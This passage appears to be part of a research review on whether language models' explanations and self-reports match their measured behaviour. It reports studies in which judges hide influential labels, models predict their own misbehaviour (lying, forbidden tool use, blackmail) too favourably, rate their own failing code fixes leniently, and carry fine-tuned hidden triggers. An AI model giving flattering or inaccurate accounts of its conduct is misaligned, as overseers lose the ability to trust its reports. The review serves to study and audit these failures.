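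Nobody swaps choices in ordinary preference training, so 91 percent isn't an error rate for preference data. Explanations for unreported swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A developer who asks reviewers for written reasons as a quality check therefore couldn't use length or writing time to identify made-up ones.

### Models told that they chose the other reply

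Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose a reply from each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 percent of the time.

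The nine models did much better than people, but they only had to read their earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with models that had first answered with only "A" or "B". DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, and three other models also became significantly worse, while six stayed nearly perfect.

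Wu concludes that some models catch a false claim by matching it against their earlier text and have no real ability to monitor themselves. That seems right about the models that got worse, but DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the claim by reading the bare letter, which was also in the conversation. It may have just gone along with the user. This is plausible because, in another part of the experiment, the models usually switched their choice when the user described it correctly but said that the other reply was much better. The median switch rate was 91.4 percent among the 13 models that received the correct version of this test.

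Because a model can change its judgement, an explanation requested afterwards can depend more on the user's last message than on the original verdict. Such a change is different from misreporting the earlier choice, and may even be reasonable when the two replies are similar. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

### Labels that change the verdict

These tests show whether a model can identify what it chose. To find out whether it can also explain why, a tester can add information that shouldn't affect the choice and check whether the explanation mentions it.

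*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The two texts in each pair were labelled with invented dates (1950 and 2025) or invented sources, such as a human and an LLM. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better text and gave a brief reason, then judged the same pair with the labels swapped.

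The researchers used two measures:

- The verdict shift rate is how far verdicts move when the labels change places. The paper defines it as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures it gives are net differences in how often the judge picks the first text. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel out.
- The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label.

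For example, GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950. With the labels swapped, it picked the same answers 42 percent of the time, so the shift was 30 percentage points. The full results for dates and for human against LLM authorship were:

| Judge | Texts | Shift towards "2025" | Shift towards "human" | Explanations that mention the label |
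|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 4 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Factual answers | 16 | 6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | 4 | 22 | 0% |

GPT-4o never mentioned the date in its explanations, and that omission may be accurate wherever the label made no difference to the verdict. But we can estimate how often a candid judge would have mentioned it. A shift of 30 points over 100 pairs means that in at least 30 pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever answer had the 2025 label. Without labels, it would have chosen one of the two answers, so the label must have reversed one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs. That is at least 30 of 200 verdicts, so a judge that mentioned the date whenever it was decisive would have done so in at least 15 percent of its explanations.

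### Judges that mention the labels

A larger study by an overlapping team, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for dates are identical in the two papers, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. For the stories, the results were:

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Mention the date | Shift towards "human" | Mention the source |
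|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

By the same reasoning, the date determined at least 35 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories, but none of its explanations mentioned the date.

Despite the paper's title, two of the judges often mentioned labels when they judged factual answers. Gemma referred to the date in 46 percent of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57 percent. The date shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points respectively, so there were more than enough mentions to cover the verdicts it decided.

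However, the same two judges mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25 and 46 percent of their explanations of factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed their verdicts (by 0 and −3 points). They seem to comment on labels whether or not the labels affect their verdicts. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore poor evidence of whether the label influenced the verdict.

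It isn't obviously wrong for the judges to consider the date when the question is factual, since an answer written in 1950 could well be out of date. It is harder to see why the date should matter for a short story, yet the judges hardly ever mentioned it when explaining their verdicts on stories. They also had to print their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have shaped the choice.

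The prompt also asked why the chosen text was better, not what had influenced the judge. A reviewer asked why she preferred a story would probably talk about the story too, even if she knew that the author's name had swayed her. The two studies therefore show that a judge's ordinary explanations can't be used to detect this kind of influence. They leave open whether a judge could report it if asked directly. The judges are also fairly old models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

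In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) look at cases where changing a label leaves a judge's verdict the same, and measure whether the explanation changes anyway. If a judge prefers the same summary under both labels but gives reasons that match whichever label it saw, at least one set of reasons was fitted to the label. They report substantial rationalisation of this kind, and much less of it when the judge has to write down evidence from the texts before stating a preference.

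### What users expect

Labels influence people's ratings as well. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first read a page describing the model's name, release year and abilities. A third of them read an accurate description, a third read about a better model than the one they would use, and the rest read about a worse one.

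Before typing anything, people who expected the better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained, even though the people who had read the flattering description were using weaker models on average.

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they were really using. That quality also didn't predict how their ratings changed. The best predictors were whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it.

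These ratings are defensible, because a description of a model is evidence about it and three short tasks aren't enough to outweigh everything else a person believes. Someone who has read that a model is the best in its family might reasonably still think it fairly intelligent after finding it a little disappointing. The ratings mislead only readers who assume they are based on what happened in the session. People normally read public leaderboard scores that way, but a leaderboard can largely avoid the problem by hiding the models' names until after the vote.

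The experiment measured the description's influence on people's ratings, but not whether they were aware of that influence. All the participants had passed a short test on the description, so they knew its contents. However, the stockings experiment suggests that many wouldn't have named it as a reason for their ratings.

### Reporting weights that training put there

The best evidence that language models can report what influences their choices comes from experiments in which researchers ask them directly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option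 with the higher weighted sum.

Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for size and 20 for ceiling height, and we ignore the other three attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for ceiling height, and flat B scores 0.3 and 0.8. Then:

- Flat A: −60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 = −50
- Flat B: −60 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.8 = −2

Macbeth takes flat B. The models saw 50 such choices for each character but never saw a weight.

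Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new pairs of options and fitted weights to their choices, as in policy capturing. These had a correlation of .84 (GPT-4o) and .87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights that the researchers had set, so the models had learned most of what the training was meant to teach. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between those reports and the weights fitted to the choices:

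| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights | .54 | .50 |
| Trained-in weights, after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Reports by the original model, which never learned the weights | .10 | −.01 |
| The model's own preferences | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own preferences, after practice at reporting | .71 | .70 |

Each practice example showed the model a question about a character's weights, followed by the right answer. In the second row, the researchers tested each model only on characters it hadn't practised on.

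The last two rows matter most for ratings. They cover 100 new characters on which the models had not been trained, so the models' choices reflected assumptions from before the experiment, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would want. Practice at reporting weights that the researchers had instilled also made the models better at reporting these existing weights. Plunkett and colleagues add that the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80, so the trained models came close. The rheumatologists who could hardly describe their own policies had not practised reporting their weights in this way.

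I trust the last two rows less than the first three. The trained-in weights were random, so common sense was no help in guessing them, as the original model's failure confirms. But almost anyone could guess that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal, and practice might have taught the models to express such guesses better on a scale from −100 to 100. Having a different model guess the same weights would help to settle whether it did.

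### Did the hint change the answer?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They designed the prompt so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. The model then had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, to what.

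Without training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right only 8.9 percent of the time. It reported in only 8.6 percent of cases that the hint had made a difference, much like the judges that saw dates and authors but didn't mention them. This time the question was direct, so a vague prompt can't explain the failure.

After training on examples with the right answers, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same training so that it could predict Qwen's answers, but it got both parts right only 58.1 percent of the time. Llama had the same evidence and about the same ability, so its much lower score suggests that Qwen was using something Llama lacked.

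Qwen may have recognized the hint's effect without observing its own reasoning. It could have answered the question again as if the hint weren't there and compared the two answers. Llama would do badly at this because it would get different questions right and wrong. The method works, but it is more like rerunning an experiment on oneself than remembering what happened. It also requires knowing which influence to ask about. The person who asked about the hint already suspected it, whereas a developer may not know that a judge prefers texts dated 2025.

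### Access to the process, or inference about it?

A model could report its weights accurately by guessing them from common sense, or by looking back at its choices and working out the pattern, as an outside observer would. Random weights and separate conversations rule out both explanations for the trained-in weights in *Self-Interpretability*. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge a third that their experiments don't rule out. While learning to choose small flats for Macbeth, the model may have learned, as a side effect, to *say* that Macbeth likes small flats. The model's choices and its reports could then be separate, and later training might change one without the other.

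If the same stored preference produces both a judge's verdicts and the report of what moved them, a change in the preference should show up in both. If the verdicts and the report have separate sources, the report may stay the same after the judge's standard has drifted, and anyone relying on it could miss the change.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence of a shared source in open models, whose internal workings they could inspect. They used the same kind of characters and choices, without any practice at reporting. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of reporting the new weights accurately. In a separate run with the largest model, accurate reports appeared much later than good choices:

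| | Correlation between choices and trained-in weights | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With Google's newer Gemma 4 models, reports were again accurate only in the larger of the two sizes tested (31 billion parameters), but this time they didn't lag behind the choices. So the original finding holds for at least one 2026 model, though a model can follow a standard very well and still be unable to state it. The replication shares an author with the original study, so one with no shared authors would be useful.

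Atkinson and colleagues think the lag is related to where the model stores a preference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they suggest that it can put a preference into words only if the preference is stored early enough for the layers that produce the report to use it. In support, they found that the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model relied on changes about five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They also found that a 14-billion-parameter model that reported badly after ordinary training became markedly more accurate in its reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

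They then measured how far the same parts of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. We would expect this if accurate reports draw on the preference itself. But the researchers built all the accurate models on the later version of the 32-billion model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference could come from the extra training, whether or not that training affected the reports. A stronger test would compare accurate and inaccurate models with the same amount of training.

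Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent those states *as* its own. They point out that a model uses its internal states when it classifies a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

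They show that some apparent successes fail even the easier half of this requirement. In one type of experiment, models learn to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did at least as well. In another, researchers alter a model's internal activity directly and ask whether it notices. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the same idea. In these cases, four open models often claimed that somebody had altered their internal activity, so they had apparently detected something odd without identifying what it was. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, but it also finds that this ability doesn't carry over easily from one model or task to another.

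For ratings, the stricter half of the requirement, that the judge represent a weight as its own, seems unnecessary. If a judge reports that it gives brevity a weight of 60 percent, a developer needs to know only that the report is accurate and that it would change if the weight did. A developer could test this by training the judge to give brevity less weight, without telling it about the change, and asking again.

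Training judges to make such reports is harder, because the training examples must include the right answers. The random weights for Macbeth's flats were known exactly, but nobody knows a judge's true weights for helpfulness. A developer could estimate them by regression on the judge's verdicts, but Kitch and Shah proved that such estimates can put two criteria in the wrong order, and the judge would then learn to report that wrong order. A more promising plan is to train the judge to report weights that the developer has instilled in it, and then ask about the weights it already had. Plunkett and colleagues found that this works to some extent when the choice is between two flats or two cereals, each described by five numbers. Two replies about compound interest have no such list, so the judge would first have to recognise which of their features it was responding to.

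## AI self-assessments compared with measured behaviour

A developer may not need a judge's exact weights. She may only want to know how a model will act, for example how often it drops a correct answer because a user insists on a wrong one. Suppose our chatbot says it would do this in 2 conversations out of 100, and a test finds that it does it in 30. There are at least three explanations for the gap:

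- Poor self-knowledge. The chatbot has no accurate information about how often it gives in.
- A different meaning. By "giving in", the chatbot means changing its answer without hearing any argument, but the tester counts every change.
- A trained answer. The chatbot has learned to say that it stands firm, whatever else it could report about its behaviour.

A more precise question would solve only the second problem. To solve the third, the developer would have to ask in a way the training doesn't cover.

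### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict measurements of their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations, which covered:

- demographic bias
- factual knowledge
- giving in to pushback
- exploiting a flawed scoring scheme
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- passing such customers on to a human
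- lying under pressure
- harmful acts, such as blackmail, by an AI agent whose goals are under threat

Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, a condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The model predicts a rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between those predictions and the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't indicate where it is more likely to abandon correct answers.

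Even perfect predictions wouldn't have a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, because the measured rates contain chance errors. Suppose a model's true rates average 30 percent and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 answers per subject, chance errors have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10, also about 10 points. Roughly half of the variance in the measured rates is noise, so the true rates would have a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.7 with the measured ones. This maximum is the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it for each model on each evaluation and dropped cases where it was below about 0.71.

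They also removed the self from the question. In one control, the model predicted what capable AI agents in general would do. In another, they averaged what the other models had predicted about themselves and used that as the prediction for this model. The average correlations with measured behaviour were:

| What the models saw | Model's prediction about itself | Model's prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
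|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models could hardly predict their own behaviour from a description alone. Seeing the exact items improved their predictions, but the typical correlation was still only 27 percent of its noise ceiling. Models did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general, so the improvement seems to come from reading the items rather than from self-knowledge.

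The last column overstates how well the other models predict, because an average of many predictions is less noisy than a single one. A fairer test compares a single model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The average correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively.

Models that saw their own measured rates in some conditions predicted their rates in the others with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28, so the models showed no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

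A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. On the knowledge test, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, since most models find the same subjects hard. On the airline test, the figure was about 97 percent, yet the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.11. This low correlation is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it appears, because the test had just seven conditions and the models had to forecast a long conversation from its opening. On the bias test, much of the variation was also specific to the model and the models saw everything relevant, but their predictions about themselves and about agents in general both scored 0.26.

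These results may reflect a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, models that saw the exact items still predicted some of what was left, with a correlation of 0.12. Most of this came from the bias and pushback tests. The two researchers point out that a model could do the same by reading the items in a way that other models don't share, so the result doesn't establish self-knowledge.

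The larger models weren't reliably better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour when the models saw the items was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The margin of error doesn't rule out a modest improvement with size.

### A flattering shift

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the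 analyses they had planned.

The models' self-reports were on average 19 points below their own measured rates, so behaving better than most doesn't fully explain why models gave themselves lower figures. Answers about agents in general were also too low, but by less. In the data used to develop the methods, they were 9 points too low, compared with 21 points when models answered about themselves.

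Some of these denials look like trained answers, most clearly in PropensityBench, the test with the forbidden tools. When models saw the exact items, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.06 with their behaviour, while their predictions about agents in general reached 0.43. The models probably didn't understand the act differently in the two questions, because both named the same act in the same situation. They could evidently tell which situations were riskier but didn't apply this to themselves. But this was knowledge about AI agents in general, so getting past the denial wouldn't necessarily reveal anything about the individual model.

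Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a method survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. One group of people says how many behaviours on a list apply to them, without saying which. Another group gets the same list plus the embarrassing item. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people the item applies to, without anyone having to admit it. For the six smaller models on four evaluations, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This would suggest that the models don't know how they behave if the method worked as well on models as on people. It may not, because a model that has learned to deny a behaviour can also leave it out of the count.

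A model that says "I would never do that" is sometimes right. Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude nine cases in which a model didn't misbehave in any condition, seven of them involving Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. A model that says "never" in such a case is right about its behaviour in the test, though it might have recognised that it was being tested. The correlations therefore show that models are bad at saying when they are likely to misbehave, but some of them may still be right that they rarely do.

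### Traits as models, people and judges see them

Questionnaires cover broader questions, such as whether a model is cautious. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* had each model rate 240 statements about chatbot habits, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, so a mismatch between answers and behaviour might only have meant that human traits don't suit chatbots. This paper instead derived its traits from the models' own answers, which fell into five groups.

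The study then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. A sample of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the same five traits, and three LLM judges rated all of them, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, so a high figure in the first column would mean that models that describe themselves as more guarded, say, also seem more guarded to people:

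| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judges agreed most about guardedness, so the models did differ in how guarded they were, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

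Even a model with perfectly accurate information about its own behaviour could do badly on this test, because it rates itself from 1 to 5 without seeing any other model's replies, much as Joan and Karl rated their own carefulness. If one model's ratings treat refusing one request in fifty as rare and another's treat it as frequent, their self-ratings may come out in the wrong order. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations avoid this problem because they compare one model's predictions across situations, so giving low figures throughout doesn't hurt a model's result. Self-reports did badly there too, so differences in how models use the scale can't be the whole explanation.

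The questionnaire also included multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model may therefore have no single self-description that could be right or wrong, because its answers may depend on the kind of question.

Verbosity had the closest match between self-report and human ratings, though the margin of error included zero. The name is a little misleading, because the statements behind it are mostly about unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. Models' self-ratings hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). Part of that gap arises because "verbose" here doesn't simply mean "long", so the low figure is not clear evidence that the models were wrong about themselves.

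### Why self-reports might match judges better than people

Responsiveness covers habits such as adapting to the user and structuring an answer well. Models' self-reports matched the LLM judges' ratings on this trait fairly well (0.53) but hardly matched people's (0.18), even though people and judges largely agreed with each other.

The human ratings were noisier because people rated far fewer replies, but correcting for the noise raised the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.26. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and the judges' ratings to 0.67, so the judges' liking for these surface features doesn't explain the difference either.

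The models and the judges may share a picture of a good assistant. Training that leads a model to describe itself as attentive may also give its replies qualities that similarly trained judges count as responsive but people care less about. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference it would explain is itself uncertain. If self-reports, people and judges all measured the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least 0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31. The observed correlation is only 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* calls the pattern suggestive, not established.

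It is still a good reason not to check self-reports against LLM judges alone. A developer who checked self-reports of responsiveness that way would conclude that they are quite accurate.

### Mismatches that aren't errors

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) linked each self-report to situations written to test it. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and reworded them as claims about giving advice. One became a claim that the model advises people who are upset with someone to try to see that person's side. They then used a language model to write scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two options, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, which left 2,262, and ten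 people chose which option was better in each.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-assessments with their behaviour only in scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. When nearly everyone agrees on the right option, a mismatch can reflect the situation rather than an inaccurate self-assessment. For example, a model may describe itself as recommending that users consider the other person's perspective, then advise a user to ignore somebody whose views are plainly harmful. That advice is a sensible exception, and the model's description of its usual advice may still be accurate.

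The same caution applies to some extent to the scenarios they kept. These dilemmas divide people, so the impulsive option in each has some merit. "I recommend thinking before acting" could be a fair summary of a model's advice across all its conversations even if it chose the quicker option in 55 percent of such dilemmas, because the statement would cover a wider range of situations than the test. A rating of 4 on a seven-point scale also doesn't have to correspond to half of the choices.

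The models' ranking is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching the midpoints of two scales. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-ratings often failed to predict this ranking too, though that could be partly because models use the scale differently, as with the five chatbot traits.

### Two ways that training could shape self-descriptions

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, attribute much of what models say about themselves to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They propose two processes:

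- Persona installation gives the model a warm, engaged self-portrait. They measure it with statements such as "even little things can make me happy".
- Attribution gating stops the model from claiming things that would sound unsafe coming from an assistant, such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power. The model can still produce these claims when it answers as a person.

The evidence for persona installation is strong. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training, and scores for warmth and engagement rose in 62 of them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose for all 11 organisations that made the models. Raw models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers restricted their answers to numbers on the scale, while the assistants answered in a chat. This difference may have contributed to the rise, but it can't simply have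 pushed every score up, since scores for the "unsafe" claims barely moved on average.

The evidence for gating is more mixed. In an earlier round with 41 assistants, the quarter that made the fewest unsafe claims gave statements about distress an average score of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The quarter that made the most unsafe claims gave average scores of 0.54 and 0.58. So the first group could give these statements higher scores, but didn't do so when answering as themselves.

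That doesn't show that anything was suppressed. A chatbot that is never overwhelmed, and knows that people sometimes are, would give the same answers.

The evidence would be stronger if post-training created the difference between a model's answers as itself and as a person, and sometimes it seems to. Before post-training, one Qwen model scored 0.47 on unsafe claims and answered about the same as itself and as a person. Afterwards, it scored 0.08 as itself and 0.37 higher as a person. But the previous generation's model of similar size moved in the opposite direction, and the average score for unsafe claims across all 67 pairs rose by 0.04. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore call gating selective. They found that larger models tended to make fewer unsafe claims after post-training (a correlation of −0.42 with size) but not before it (0.11). They noticed this pattern while exploring the data,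 so it needs to be confirmed with new models.

Plisiecki and colleagues limit their theory to how models present themselves, because there is no measured behaviour to compare with statements about happiness and distress. The flattering shift found by Blandfort and Pawar has a similar form, because those models also denied about themselves what they would attribute to other agents. In that case, measurements showed that the denials were too favourable. Whether the same training causes both effects is unknown.

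### The same work, rated in two places

A model can also assess a particular piece of work rather than its general habits. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how correct each fix was, using the same rubric throughout. They report testing ten models but list eleven, all from 2024 or 2025.

The model rated fixes in three settings. In the first, the fix appeared in a new conversation, presented as something the user had supplied. In the second, the model rated a fix it had written in its previous message. In the third, it wrote and rated the fix in a single message. The bugs came with automatic tests, which showed whether each fix worked.

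When models rated their own fixes in a new conversation, they gave a randomly chosen working fix a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the fix was in the model's previous message and 89 percent when it was in the same message as the rating. The models raised their ratings mainly for failing fixes, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't restore the original accuracy.

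In a simulation where an AI agent handles a company's emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just disclosed them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the work to that model, another model or nobody. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when Khullar and colleagues replaced the model's own message with another model's code. The bias seems to require both that the model wrote the words and that they appear as its own message in the conversation.

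The response consistency test suggested earlier would therefore probably miss most of the bias, because it only adds or removes a label saying the chatbot wrote the reply. The tester should also have the chatbot rate the reply right after writing it.

The design largely rules out two of the three explanations. The rubric was the same in every setting, so there is no obvious reason its words would have changed meaning. The models were also able to spot the faults, since they did so in a new conversation. The third explanation, a trained answer, is possible if training rewards models for staying consistent with what they have already written. Alternatively, whatever led the model to make the mistake may still influence its rating. Khullar and colleagues leave the cause open.

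### Helping a model to report a hidden behaviour

Models can report more about themselves with the right help. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models that had acquired an odd behaviour through fine-tuning. One switched to French whenever a rare code word appeared in the prompt. Another gave false answers to trivia questions, such as Paris for the capital of Latvia. When asked whether anything was unusual about them, such models generally didn't mention the behaviour.

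Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter for each model, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two serves as a direction that represents the new behaviour.
2. Train the adapter to keep the model's internal activity closer to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself.
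3. During that training, also penalise activity typical of performing a behaviour instead of describing it. Otherwise the model may simply answer in French.

They tested the method on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. For comparison, they used an earlier method that trains one adapter on many other models and then applies it to a new one:

| | Adapter made for the model | Earlier method |
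|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| False reports | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The earlier method's hit rate ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the behaviour, while the new method had some success with every behaviour. The earlier method still did better on three of the seven hidden behaviours.

The hit rate counts a prompt as a hit if at least one of five answers to it describes the behaviour correctly. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, so a rate of 0.66 could mean that only one answer in five is correct. The false-report rate is the share of all answers that confidently describe a behaviour the model doesn't have. An auditor who used the new method without knowing the model's real behaviour would still have to sort the correct reports from many false ones. Even correct reports are usually right only about the behaviour ("I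 switch to French"), and the circumstances they give for it are often made up.

The method also needs the model's fine-tuning data, which an auditor could read directly, so the reports are most useful when the model has learned something broader than its examples. The model that learned to give false trivia answers also began to give false answers to other questions in some circumstances. With the adapter, it reported, "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true." An LLM judge found that 420 of that model's 500 answers described a general tendency of this kind, but people who checked a sample of such verdicts from three models accepted only about 30 percent of them.

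One experiment suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned, not just on its fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points in its fine-tuning and trained an adapter for each. All five versions came from the same data, but the hit rate was at most 0.08 for the two earliest, which hadn't yet learned to switch reliably, and above 0.50 for the three that had.

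Whether this is self-knowledge is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers located the behaviour in the model's activity and the adapter carried it into the answer. The distinction may not matter to an auditor. Using a removable adapter also avoids a problem that Blandfort and Pawar met when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each model was partly describing its behaviour before the training.

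### A design that could separate the three explanations

The French-switching experiment points to a more general test. A developer could train our chatbot to give in to pushback more often, without ever describing the change to it, and compare its answers before and after. She would ask about a trait ("How easily do you give in?"), a specific act ("In how many of 100 such conversations would you change a correct answer?") and a comparison ("In which of these two situations would you be more likely to change it?"). The second situation would be one where the training had left its behaviour alone. Each explanation predicts a different result:

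| Explanation | Trait question | Specific act | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | No change | No change | No change |
| A different meaning | Little or no change | Answer moves with behaviour | Answer moves with behaviour |
| A trained answer | No change | No change | Answer moves with behaviour |

Asking a chatbot to compare two situations doesn't require it to admit how often it does something. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models that had only descriptions did better with comparisons than with direct questions, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. Choosing between two situations may also just be easier than estimating a number. To check for this, the developer should include some harmless behaviours, which the chatbot has no reason to deny.

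She would also need to ask the chatbot about AI agents in general. Training might change its view of how all such agents behave, and that alone would change its answers about itself. If both sets of answers changed by the same amount, the test wouldn't have shown that the chatbot knows anything about itself in particular.

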